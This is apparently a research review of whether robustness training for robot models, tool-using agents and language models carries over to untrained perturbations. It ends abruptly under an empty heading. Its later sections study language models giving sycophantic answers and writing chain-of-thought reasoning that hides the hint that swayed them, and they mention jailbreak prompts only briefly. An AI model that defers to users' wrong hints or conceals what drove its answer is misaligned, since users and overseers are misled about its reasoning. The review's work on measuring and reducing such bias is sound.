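Optimism about weak grips and early releases fell in both groups and both models. For wrist tilt, each new model made two fewer errors than the released model in group A but four more in group B. Results for contact oscillation improved only in group A, which has just 13 such failures. The carry-slip results are too sparse to interpret, since the only change is on one failure in group A. The researchers did not run this test for the sixth type, approach overshoot.

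An average over all five types would hide these differences. The released model was optimistic about 152 of the 219 failures, and the two new models were optimistic about 102 and 105. That looks like solid transfer, even though results on wrist tilt got slightly worse.

Similarity between types could explain the pattern. A weak grip and an early release can both leave the object outside the gripper, and whenever the researchers left out one, the other stayed in training. None of the other five types is that similar to wrist tilt. The improvement may therefore be transfer between similar types, which would make it weak evidence about whether training carries over to failures of a different kind.

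The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The two models trained without weak grips used the same training data, yet one was optimistic about 14 of the 31 failures in group A and the other about 6. There is no fair figure for direct training to compare them with, because the main CureWM model had trained on the exact replays used to test it. It was optimistic about only 17% of the 242 failures in the two groups.

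### The same demonstrations in training and testing

Xu and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that training could still include other replays of the same source demonstrations, even though they removed every replay of the omitted type. CureWM leaves the robot's movements unchanged until it intervenes, so a weak-grip replay in the test can have the same starting scene and opening movements as an early-release replay in training.

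This shared material is a leak, because the model may do better on the test partly by recognising the scene. It could not succeed just by associating each scene with failure, since training also included successful replays of the same demonstrations. But a new type of failure may be easier to spot in a familiar scene. The experiment therefore tests whether learning carries over to a new failure type in scenes the model may already know, rather than in new ones.

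Closing the leak requires splitting the data by demonstration as well as by failure type. The leave-one-out models could be run on the main evaluation set, whose 484 failures and 1,196 successful altered replays all come from demonstrations that were not used to make CureWM's altered training data. This would reduce the overlap but not remove it, because most of the set's demonstrations still appear, unaltered, in the model's original training data. Only 53 of the 484 failures come from demonstrations that were absent from that data too. On those, optimism was 28% for the comparison model and 11% for CureWM, which is encouraging, but the 53 failures come from only three demonstrations.

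### Less optimism about successes as well

The successful replays would also help identify a model that predicts failure every time. Such a model gets a perfect score on value optimism, which counts only failures. On LIBERO-10, another set of tasks, the released model was optimistic about just 2.5% of failures but wrongly predicted failure for 99.7% of successes.

Xu and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately by labelling all 822 altered replays as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model was optimistic about only 10% of the failures in its training data, better than CureWM's 17%, but its average prediction for successful movements had dropped to 0.147, only 0.062 above its average for failures. On new replays that difference was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM.

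The problem also appeared with correct labels. In one comparison, the researchers trained one model on 140 failures from a robot's own attempts at the tasks and another on 140 CureWM failures. They matched the number of failures per task, the successful replays and the number of training steps.

| Training data | Value optimism | Average value, failures | Average value, successes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
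| Original data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| Plus the robot's own failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Plus CureWM failures | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the robot's own failures reduced optimism by 12 points, but mostly by lowering predictions for all movements. Training on CureWM's failures lowered predictions for failing movements and hardly changed those for successful ones. The budgets were the same, so CureWM's advantage cannot come from more training or more failures, but it could come from the type or timing of the failures, which the researchers did not match.

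The leave-one-type-out results also cover only failures, so the decreases for weak grip and early release may partly reflect pessimism, a form of response bias. The wrist-tilt result counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because a model that had become pessimistic about all altered movements should also have become less optimistic about tilts. But pessimism can be limited to one kind of movement. When CureWM did train on wrist tilts, the share of successful tilted replays that it wrongly predicted would fail rose from 35% to 68%.

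#### A score that requires the right change

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, use a score that is harder to raise in this way. They trained models to control a real robot arm and tried to break three bad habits with three additions to the training data:

- reaching for whatever is prominent in the wrist camera, which they counter with images containing distracting objects;
- reacting to a familiar noun and ignoring the verb, which they counter with more detailed instructions;
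- carrying on after a missed grasp, which they counter with relabelled recordings of random and failed movements.

For each habit, GroundFscore combines the model's responses to two kinds of input edit. The first kind should leave the robot's action unchanged, and the second should change it by a known amount. If R is the unwanted response to the first kind and S is the share of the required change that the model makes in response to the second, the score is 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R). A model that ignores its input has S = 0 and scores zero.

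They trained with all eight combinations of the three additions, so we can calculate how much of the full gain remains when one is missing.

| Addition left out | Habit score: base, without it, with all three | Retained gain in habit score | Retained gain in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting objects | 0.28, 0.31, 0.62 | 9% | 62% |
| Detailed instructions | 0.24, 0.28, 0.57 | 12% | 57% |
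| Random and failed movements | 0.19, 0.24, 0.53 | 15% | 52% |

The models keep more than half of the gain in task success but very little of the gain in the score for the habit that the missing addition targeted. The margins of error on that score (0.03 to 0.04) are about as large as the gains. Task success depends on several abilities, so it can stay high without any improvement in the ability left out of training. The three additions are much less alike than PROVE's four edit types, which may be why so little carried over between them.

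### Holding out tasks and keeping the perturbations

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) also reports robustness that carries over, but it holds out tasks instead of perturbations. The benchmark applies 42 perturbation types to LIBERO's tabletop tasks and reserves eight tasks for testing. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a robot-control model, on ten of these types, grouped into five families that each pair a change made before the robot starts with a similar change made while it is moving. They then tested the model on the reserved tasks with the same five families.

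| Perturbation family | Success before | Success after | Reported gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object position | 61.9% | 68.8% | 6.9 |
| Position of the receiving object | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.1 |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% | 76.5 |
| Camera calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% | 12.7 |
| Robot state | 78.7% | 91.7% | 12.9 |

Success rates under changes in robot state and camera calibration rose by almost the same number of points, although the paper concludes that robustness transfers well to the first and poorly to the second. It bases this on the success rates after the extra training, 91.7% for robot state and 20.8% for camera calibration, but the model already handled most changes in robot state before that training. Robot state did improve more when measured by the share of failures removed, which was 61% compared with 14% for camera calibration. The receiving object's position,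 which the paper also counts as a case of successful transfer, gained only 2.1 points. Path obstacles account for most of the average improvement of 22.2 points, and the other four families gained about 9 points on average.

These results show something narrower, which is whether a robot trained on a perturbation in some tasks can cope with the same perturbation in others. Even the test tasks were not entirely new, because half of the fine-tuning data was unperturbed demonstrations of all 40 original tasks, including the eight in the test. There is no comparison with a model fine-tuned on those demonstrations alone, so some of the smaller gains could come from this extra practice, though it can hardly explain a 76.5-point gain on path obstacles.

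Another robotics paper, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), distinguishes these questions. It describes its main experiment as a test on separate runs with the same family of camera changes, and it tests camera positions outside the training range in another experiment. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports transfer results only for the five trained families, but it could also test its fine-tuned model on the 32 perturbation types it left out of fine-tuning.

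Its leaderboard contains a rough test of new perturbations. One model, OpenVLA-OFT+, had trained on perturbed data from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier benchmark, while a closely related model had trained only on the original LIBERO tasks. Their average success rates were 59.2% and 59.3% on changes made before the robot starts, and 63.8% and 64.3% on changes made while it is moving. OpenVLA-OFT+ therefore gained no overall advantage from its earlier robustness training, even though some of the perturbations were familiar to it, since both benchmarks include camera changes.

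## Two training methods that match on trained tool changes and differ on new ones

In most of the experiments so far, the models were trained on different perturbations. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) trained two tool-using agents on the same perturbations and changed only the training objective. Both objectives rewarded correct tool calls, but one also penalized the agent for making different choices when the same tools were presented in two ways. The agents scored within about a point of each other on the kind of perturbation used in training. On some perturbations that were new to both, the agent trained with the penalty scored two to three points higher.

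### Why reward alone cannot tell the agents apart

An agent's interface is the list of tools it can call, with each tool's name, description and arguments (the values the tool needs). Suppose the right tool for weather questions is always named "forecast" during training. An agent could learn either to read the descriptions or to call anything named "forecast". Both habits produce the same calls and earn the same reward until someone renames the tool.

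The second habit can lower an agent's score sharply. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the actions in WebShop, a simulated online shop, but kept the descriptions of what each action did. The score of AgentLM-7B, an agent that had trained on recordings of another model using the shop, fell from 55.2 to below 3. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, show how far apart two models with equally good training rewards can be on a test in principle. If a share m of the test prompts uses a format absent from training, the models' test rewards can differ by as much as m times the full range of the reward. For example, if 30% of the prompts use new formats and the reward is between 0 and 1, the difference can reach 0.3.

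### The trained perturbation and the penalty

Tajdini and colleagues' method, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), first replaces every tool and argument name with a neutral one, called a canonical name, so that forecast(city, date) becomes function_01(arg_01, arg_02). The descriptions stay the same, so the agent has to read them. When the agent is in use, a small program called an adapter renames the tools in the same way and translates the agent's calls back to the original names.

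The researchers then make a perturbed copy of each training example in three steps:

1. They give every tool a degraded twin, a copy whose description marks it as worse (deprecated or slower, for example) or which has an unrelated argument in place of one that the task needs.
2. They give all the tools new numbers.
3. They shuffle the order of the tools and their arguments.

Multi-interface training, the comparison method, rewards correct calls on both versions. CIPR does this too, and adds the penalty.

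At each decision, the agent assigns a probability to every available action, which means calling one of the tools or replying without a call. The researchers built the perturbed copy, so they know which tools correspond. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the canonical interface and q(a) its probability under the other one. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

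D(q‖p) = Σ q(a) ln[q(a) / p(a)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives the forecast tool a probability of 0.90, a weather-history tool 0.05 and a plain reply 0.05. After renumbering, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Then

D = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.90) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) ≈ 0.44

The forecast tool is the agent's first choice both times, so a test that records only the first choice would show no difference. The penalty would be zero only if all three probabilities matched.

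CIPR applies the penalty in two ways. The rescoring term takes one response, renumbers the tools in it, and averages the divergence over its decisions. The rollout term has the agent write several new responses to each version, since a longer list of tools may call for different reasoning, and compares the average probabilities. The full objective is

L = L_task + λ₁ KL_rescore + λ₂ KL_rollout

where L_task is the ordinary training loss and the two λs set the weight of each term. Training treats p as fixed and moves q towards it. A twin exists only in the perturbed copy, so its p is practically zero and any probability the agent gives it is expensive. The rollout term therefore trains the agent to avoid degraded tools as well as to be consistent.

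### Equal scores on the trained perturbation

Tajdini and colleagues tested the agents on 2,501 tasks from BFCL, with 13 perturbation types adapted from the test set of Zhou and colleagues. They report results for three groups of perturbations, none of which appeared in training. The first group adds typos to the request or distractors to the tool list. In the second, a costlier or slower tool does the same job as the correct one, and the request is for the cheap or fast option. The third uses the same pairs of tools, but the request includes no preference, only an instruction to describe the tools before acting. The table shows the percentage of correct calls for agents built on two base models.

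| Test | Qwen2.5-3B: multi-interface | Qwen2.5-3B: CIPR | Difference | Qwen3.5-4B: multi-interface | Qwen3.5-4B: CIPR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 74.0 | 74.9 | +0.9 | 84.8 | 85.0 | +0.2 |
| Trained perturbation | 68.2 | 68.8 | +0.6 | 84.8 | 83.8 | −1.0 |
| Typos and distractors | 71.5 | 72.2 | +0.7 | 84.1 | 84.5 | +0.4 |
| Cost and latency, preference stated | 51.5 | 53.6 | +2.1 | 84.2 | 84.6 | +0.4 |
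| Cost and latency, no preference stated | 39.6 | 42.3 | +2.7 | 70.7 | 73.0 | +2.3 |

The two methods scored nearly the same on the trained perturbation, so CIPR's advantage on the new ones is unlikely to come only from having learned the trained one better. On the 4B model, CIPR did a point worse on the trained perturbation and still gained 2.3 points in the last row. Taori and colleagues used similar logic in comparing image classifiers at equal clean accuracy. Tajdini and colleagues also trained both agents themselves, on the same 3,920 examples with the same recipe, which removes the doubt about a borrowed reference model that affected the runtime-error study.

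Chance is harder to rule out, because each configuration was trained only once and the 95% confidence intervals (at most 2.0 points either side of a score) reflect only the choice of test items. Two methods with matching scores on trained changes could still differ on new ones by chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. Accuracy on the ordinary test was always between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on new sentences that swapped subject and object it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

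Results from reinforcement learning on models like these often vary less than that between runs. *QLPO* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points over three runs on Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over five other benchmarks. If the same applied here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about one point, and gains of 2.1 and 2.7 points would be reasonably good evidence. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that locate items on a screen, three runs differed by at most 0.9 points on any test. But scores on a new perturbation may well vary more than scores on familiar benchmarks, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats a two-point gain from a single run as indefensible.

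### What the ablations add

Tajdini and colleagues removed parts of CIPR one at a time on the 3B model. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on the cost and latency tests with a stated preference from 53.6% to 51.7%. Removing the twins instead lowered it to 48.1%, so the choice of training perturbation mattered almost three times as much as the penalty. The penalty did little without the twins. With it, accuracy was 0.6 points higher when the perturbed copy only reordered the tools and 0.4 points lower when the copy only added one similar tool.

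The same tests also show how the order of the tools affected each agent:

| Training | Correct tool before the worse one | Worse tool first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (original interfaces only) | 59.7 | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| Multi-interface | 56.7 | 46.7 | 51.7 |
| CIPR | 60.5 | 46.9 | 53.7 |

Training on perturbed interfaces greatly reduced the agent's dependence on order. The penalty should reduce it further, but adding it widened the difference between the two orders from 10.0 to 13.6 points, with a gain of 3.8 points when the correct tool came first and only 0.2 when the worse one did. If CIPR had only made the agent better at comparing descriptions, we would expect a gain in both orders. The agent may have become slightly better at comparing tools and slightly more inclined to pick the earlier one (a response bias), but one run per method is too few to tell.

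### How much the renaming does by itself

The adapter changes the test as well as the training. In the cost and latency tests, the worse tool keeps the familiar name and the correct tool gets a new one. Canonical names remove this misleading cue before the agent sees it, so an agent can score better without having learned anything.

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) takes this approach to its limit. Its method, PA-Tool, writes new tool names from the descriptions alone, so the model receives the same names however corrupted the originals are. This makes it robust to corrupted names without any training.

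Tajdini and colleagues also ran the standard agent through the adapter, so we can separate the contributions. The scores below are averages over the three groups of new perturbations.

| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original names | 40.6 | 76.4 |
| Standard training, canonical names | 49.5 | 73.4 |
| Multi-interface training, canonical names | 54.2 | 79.7 |
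| CIPR, canonical names | 56.1 | 80.7 |

On the 3B model, CIPR beats standard training by 15.5 points. Renaming the tools accounts for 8.9 of these, the perturbed interfaces for 4.7, and the consistency penalty for 1.9. Renaming also cut the untrained 3B model's robustness gap from 29.8 to 18.3 points, slightly below CIPR's 18.8. On the 4B model, renaming lowered the average, so the improvement there came from training.

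Both agents use the adapter, so it cannot explain the differences between CIPR and multi-interface training, but it does limit what we can claim about the CIPR agent. With the original names and the correct tool first, the 3B CIPR agent got only 28.7% of the stated-preference tests right, compared with 60.5% under canonical names. The standard agent got 29.6% with the original names, so CIPR evidently did not teach this agent to choose the correct tool when names are misleading.

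The training helped with unfamiliar action names in WebShop. When the researchers renamed the actions "search" and "click" to "find" and "press", AgentLM-7B's reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5. They then trained a copy to match the original agent's choices under neutral names. This copy scored 76.0 with "find" and "press" and no adapter. The gain is large, but the copy had trained on renamed actions, so the synonyms were a new type within a trained category. The researchers also did not train a version without the consistency penalty, so the result does not show that the penalty was necessary. When they swapped the two names, the original agent and the copy both scored zero.

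### How new the new perturbations were

The latency tests are quite close to the trained perturbation. In training, some of the twins' descriptions marked them as slower, and an agent that called the original instead earned a reward. The paper overlooks this when it describes cost and latency as the hardest test on the grounds that training never rewarded a preference for cheaper or faster tools.

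The scores for individual types fit this explanation on the 3B model, where CIPR's advantage over multi-interface training averaged 4.1 points on the latency tests but only 0.7 on the cost tests. On the 4B model, in the tests with no stated preference, the advantage was larger on cost (2.7 points) than on latency (1.8). The 4B result is better evidence that some of the training carried over, although twins marked as deprecated could also have taught the agent to prefer the tool with the better description.

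Most of the distractors also resemble the twins, since they are copies of a tool with altered descriptions or parameters. Typos in the request are the only perturbation clearly different from the twins. With typos, CIPR's advantage was 0.9 points on the 3B model, the same as on original tasks, and 1.1 points on the 4B model.

### Original accuracy and the other benchmarks

Part of the 3B agent's improvement may be general, since its accuracy on original tasks rose by 0.9 points. Its robustness gap was 18.8 points, only 1.0 below the multi-interface agent's, with a margin of error of up to 1.5 points on each gap. The 4B agent's original accuracy hardly changed, and its gap was 4.2 points compared with 5.1.

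Results on two further benchmarks are less favourable. On τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers, the 4B CIPR agent had the smallest gap in both the airline and the retail tasks. But in retail it scored lower than the untrained model on both the original tasks (57.3 against 65.3) and the perturbed ones (an average of about 56 against 59), so a company choosing by the gap would again get the worse agent. The airline scores are too noisy to interpret, with margins of 12 to 14 points.

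RoTBench corrupts the names of tools and their parameters. The researchers applied its corruptions to the canonical names too, so the adapter could not undo them. The two 3B agents tied at 36.3%. On the 4B model, CIPR scored 39.7% and multi-interface training 49.0%, with margins of error of about 3.6 points. CIPR was also well behind on RoTBench's uncorrupted tasks, at 43.8% against 52.4%, so it seems to have been worse at the benchmark generally rather than less robust. This weakens the case for the penalty, because either the penalty does harm on some tasks or single runs can differ by far more than the 2.3 points CIPR gained in the BFCL tests.

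Tang and colleagues tested a similar penalty on models that answer questions about images, with three runs per configuration. Their full method also trains on several prompt templates and separates the reward for format from the reward for content. With only those two parts, average accuracy on exam questions was the same on unfamiliar templates as on the standard one. When they added artificially altered prompts and the consistency penalty, accuracy was 0.6 points higher on the unfamiliar templates, but they treat differences below about 1.5 points as inconclusive.

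## Training against one reasoning bias and testing on eight others

The consistency penalty trained tool-using agents to make the same choice when their tools were presented differently. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, had already applied a similar idea to written reasoning. They trained a language model to resist one kind of misleading hint, then tested it on eight other biases.

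Language models often answer better when they first write out their reasoning, but that reasoning can be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answers a question about oil spills. Given only the question, it reasons that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supports option A. When the prompt also hints at option B, it argues instead that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients.

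Chua and colleagues call this biased reasoning. Someone who read only the second answer could not tell that a hint had caused it. The researchers checked 1,040 biased answers by hand, and for seven of the nine biases the reasoning contained no mention of the influence.

### Training on the model's own reasoning

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and save its response.
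2. Add a hint to the question that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Train the model to give the saved response to the question with the hint.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the training loss as

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(y | x)

where y is the saved response, x is a prompt with a hint, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that response to that prompt. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to respond as if the hint were absent.

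BCT doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, because it trains the model to give the same answer with a hint as it gives without one, even when that answer is wrong. It can therefore be used on questions too hard for people to grade, but the model has to behave acceptably without the hint. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen misalignment a model already has.

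The training hint was always a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is (B)". This exploits sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases and a negated version, and varied where the hint appeared. They chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct and the model could not succeed by always rejecting it.

### The eight held-out biases

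- **Are you sure?** The user questions a correct answer, and the test counts how often the model changes it.
- **Earlier answer.** The conversation shows the model giving a wrong answer, which it then has to explain.
- **Wrong example.** The prompt includes the same question earlier, with a wrong answer.
- **Wrong argument.** The user supplies reasoning for a wrong option but claims not to know if it is right.
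- **Squares.** A black square marks the correct option in the examples and a wrong option in the final question.
- **Hindsight.** The model judges whether bets were sensible. In the examples the sensible bets all paid off, but in the final question the outcome is misleading.
- **Distractor fact.** The prompt adds something irrelevant about a wrong option, such as where its first letter comes in the alphabet.
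- **Answer position.** The model compares two pieces of text, and the test counts how often swapping their order changes its verdict.

For most of the biases, the biased reasoning rate is the share of answers that match the wrong hint, minus the share that pick that option without the hint. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the suggested wrong answer 35.5% of the time with the hint and 12.5% of the time without it, so its rate was 23.0 points. BCT cut the rate to 3.1 points, an 86% reduction. For "Are you sure?" and answer position, every change of answer counts as bias.

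The table shows how often each model gave the biased answer, with margins of error. The last two columns show the reduction in the biased reasoning rate. The table uses the correct labels for arguments and facts, which the paper's appendix swaps.

| Bias | Original (%) | Control (%) | BCT (%) | Reduction, control | Reduction, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 35.5 ± 3.8 | 29.0 ± 2.8 | 15.6 ± 2.2 | 28% | 86% |
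| Are you sure? | 49.5 ± 4.0 | 38.6 ± 2.9 | 17.0 ± 2.2 | 22% | 66% |
| Earlier answer | 45.7 ± 4.0 | 44.0 ± 3.0 | 37.0 ± 2.9 | 5% | 26% |
| Wrong example | 48.0 ± 4.0 | 40.0 ± 2.9 | 22.8 ± 2.4 | 22% | 71% |
| Wrong argument | 79.3 ± 2.8 | 84.5 ± 2.4 | 71.7 ± 3.0 | −8% | 11% |
| Squares | 64.2 ± 3.8 | 46.7 ± 3.0 | 33.7 ± 2.7 | 34% | 59% |
| Hindsight | 47.6 ± 3.0 | 46.6 ± 2.0 | 38.2 ± 1.7 | 3% | 27% |
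| Distractor fact | 26.0 ± 3.5 | 24.2 ± 2.6 | 18.2 ± 2.3 | 13% | 58% |
| Answer position | 51.2 ± 4.0 | 48.2 ± 2.9 | 48.6 ± 2.9 | 6% | 5% |
| Average of the eight held-out biases | 51.7 ± 2.4 | 46.6 ± 1.9 | 35.8 ± 1.8 | 12% | 37% |

The percentage reductions are less certain where the original bias was small. Distractor facts raised the share of biased answers by only 13.5 points from a baseline of 12.5%, which has a margin of error of 2.6 points. Moving the baseline to either end of that margin would change the 58% reduction to 48% or 72%.

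### What the control excludes

The control model also trained on its own responses, with the same amount of text and the same general instruction data, but its prompts contained no hints. It shows the effect of further training on the model's own answers alone. The studies of runtime errors and image captions had no such control from the same team.

The control also became less biased. Biased answers on the held-out tests fell by 15.9 points with BCT and by 5.1 with the control, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on the hints. BCT's average reduction is 29% relative to the control, rather than 37%. BCT still beat the control on every held-out bias except answer position (p < 0.001 for each). Each result averages eight training runs, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference.

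When the training hints used a single wording instead of the paraphrases, the average held-out reduction was only 20%, compared with 12% for the control. About two thirds of BCT's advantage over the control therefore depended on varying the wording of hints for the one trained bias.

The control does not show what the model learned from the hints. It may, for example, have learned to stick to its first answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the rate at which a model changes its answers depends on both how far a claim moves the model and how firmly it held its answer. This is a particular concern for "Are you sure?", where a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score.

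### Eight tests of one training run

If Chua and colleagues had held out only one bias, their conclusion would have depended heavily on which one they picked. They would have reported a 71% reduction with wrong examples but almost none with answer position. The eight tests show that robustness carried over widely but unevenly, and they give some idea of where it stops.

The clearest failure is on answer-position bias. The researchers suggest that the model learned to ignore biasing text, which a comparison of two answers doesn't contain. Training on this bias directly would also be difficult, because BCT needs an unbiased prompt and the answers always have to appear in some order. A developer could reward the model for reaching the same verdict in both orders, but neither order gives an unbiased response to train on.

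BCT also did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases of the same question. The researchers gave it ten versions of each question and measured the spread of its answers as entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree. Entropy was 1.01 bits for the original model and 1.10 for both the BCT and control models.

All eight tests examine the effects of training on one bias, so they can't show whether training on black squares, for example, would protect a model from a user's suggestions. Chua and colleagues also did not train on each held-out bias directly, so we cannot calculate retained gain as we could for image captions. The 26% reduction for earlier answers may be most or very little of what direct training could achieve.

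#### Separate mechanisms or one habit?

The eight biases that Chua and colleagues held out are separate categories if all nine biases work through different mechanisms. But if most of the nine exploit the same habit of deferring to cues in the prompt, several of the held-out biases are only types within the trained category, which makes the test much weaker.

Their results show no clear pattern. They thought that earlier answers and wrong examples were perhaps the most similar to the trained bias, because all three explicitly present an option as correct. But the reduction was 26% for one and 71% for the other.

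In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked inside other models for a mechanism shared by four of the nine biases: suggested answers, earlier answers, wrong examples and distractor facts. They studied attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In three models, they reset the output of eight heads to what it would have been without the hint. This reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that hints had changed, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

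They then chose the heads using only three biases and tested them on the fourth. In the two models they tried, these heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the changed answers. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, though it comes from multiple-choice questions that the models answered without written reasoning. The same heads had only a modest effect on free-form answers.

However, it is not settled whether a single habit explains these biases. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that the biases do not share one internal representation, and that their overlap differs between models. The findings are compatible if a model detects different hints in different ways but uses some of the same attention heads to carry them into its answer. In that case, the eight tests provide more evidence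 than one test would, but less than eight independent tests would.

### Results in newer models

The 2024 percentages describe a model several generations old, but newer models still have the problem. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five reasoning models that accept both images and text. When users pressed them over several turns, sycophancy appeared in up to 95.7% of the reasoning on one set of medical images.

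Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to several of Google's Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash. BCT made the models less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion. But the test used new questions with the same kind of hint as in training, so it doesn't show whether the effect carries over to other kinds of hint. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, the researchers reported a single score across familiar and unfamiliar disguises.

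Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran a closer retest in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on suggested answers and tested five of the original held-out biases: earlier answers, distractor facts, wrong examples, wrong arguments and squares. They compared BCT with three related methods. Two match the model's internal activity with and without the hint, and the third, RMCT, uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted option about as often as it would without the hint.

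All four methods made the models less likely to follow the trained hint, but transfer to the five other hints was weaker. On Llama, BCT lowered the average rate of following those hints by only 0.05 percentage points. RMCT did best on both models, though much of its advantage on Gemma came from a bias towards answering D. Gemma trained with RMCT answered D on 54% of questions without hints, and a model that favours D will often avoid a wrong hint towards A, B or C. After a rough correction for this bias, RMCT was close to BCT on Gemma but still clearly ahead on Llama.

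The control trained each model on its own answers without hints. On Gemma, it achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction for the trained hint, but it made Llama follow hints more.

The Llama result does not refute the original finding, because the replication was not exact. Gupta and colleagues used 1,213 training questions instead of 10,000, asked for answers without written reasoning, and placed every training hint before the question, while the test hints appeared in various places. Position mattered a great deal. When hints came at the very end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal activity reduced hint-following by less than a tenth. Some of the weak transfer to new kinds of hint may therefore be weak transfer to new positions.

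Resetting the shared heads in the trained models corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that hints had caused, so those heads were still in use. For the two methods that match internal activity, most of the change was in earlier layers. This suggests that training can weaken a particular hint before it reaches the shared heads. Other hints could still get through, so training against one bias may not fix others that share the same mechanism.

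#### A reinforcement-learning successor

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained newer models on made-up claims of majority support, such as "90% of people choose X". Half the claims favoured the right answer and half a wrong one. Training rewarded correct answers and penalised following a claim to a wrong answer. Unlike BCT, this method requires correct labels.

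The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in how often a model kept its answer when a hint favoured the wrong option.

| Model and test | Majority claim (trained) | Claim of authority | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 16.4 | 4.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 18.2 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedQA | 9.5 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, HellaSwag | 8.5 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.6 | 27.0 | 20.4 |

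The gains on authority appear in every row, so robustness seems to carry over to that untrained hint. The paper's headline figure, a 39.1-point gain on distraction, is harder to trust. Every other gain on distraction is much smaller, and there may be a copying error in the untrained model's distraction scores. All four are almost identical on the validation and test sets, even though the two sets cover different subjects and the model's scores on the other biases mostly differ between them.

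Training again transferred little to swaps in the order of the options. For Qwen3-4B, the share of unchanged answers fell from 38.6% to 36.4% when the correct option came second, though it rose from 66.6% to 84.1% when the correct option came first. Some transfer to untrained hints has therefore appeared in newer models, but the models tested had at most eight billion parameters. The study of Gemini 2.5 Flash did not test untrained hints separately.

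### Hints that are correct

Chua and colleagues used only wrong hints in their tests, so a model could score perfectly by ignoring everything the user said about the answer. They found signs of this on a group of tasks in which the model has to follow instructions that look mistaken, such as repeating a sentence with its errors. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after BCT, compared with 49.5% for the control.

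Gupta and colleagues tested questions that the model got wrong without help and found that, when the hint came before the options, all four methods reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. They also trained versions of BCT that took account of whether the hint was right, but these mostly weakened the protection against wrong hints too. The skill that carries over may therefore be little more than giving hints less weight, which is a form of response bias when the hints in a test are always wrong.

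Wang and colleagues had more success with their balanced training. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy with a correct majority claim rose from 83.8% to 91.9%. When they trained only on wrong claims, the model kept its answer more often when shown a wrong claim than the balanced model did (84.2% against 80.0%), so a test that used only wrong claims would have ranked it first. But with correct claims, the share of unchanged answers fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

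## Text models trained on the test suites meant to examine them

A test made up only of wrong hints can favour a model that has learned to reject every hint. A similar problem arises when developers train a model on the tests that exposed its weaknesses. A behavioural test suite checks a language model's abilities one at a time, using short examples of features such as negation, typos and swapped names. Programs generate many of these examples from templates, so a model that fails on negation and is then trained on more negation examples may learn the templates instead of the ability.

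One reading comprehension suite, for example, pairs the text "Maria is an intern. Austin is an editor" with the question "Who is not an intern?" A model could answer thousands of such questions with a rule that works only for sentences of this form, and still misread "not" in a newspaper article.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, trained models on parts of a test suite and tested them on the rest. They held out progressively larger parts, so their results show how much the conclusion depends on how much is held out.

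### Three kinds of expectation

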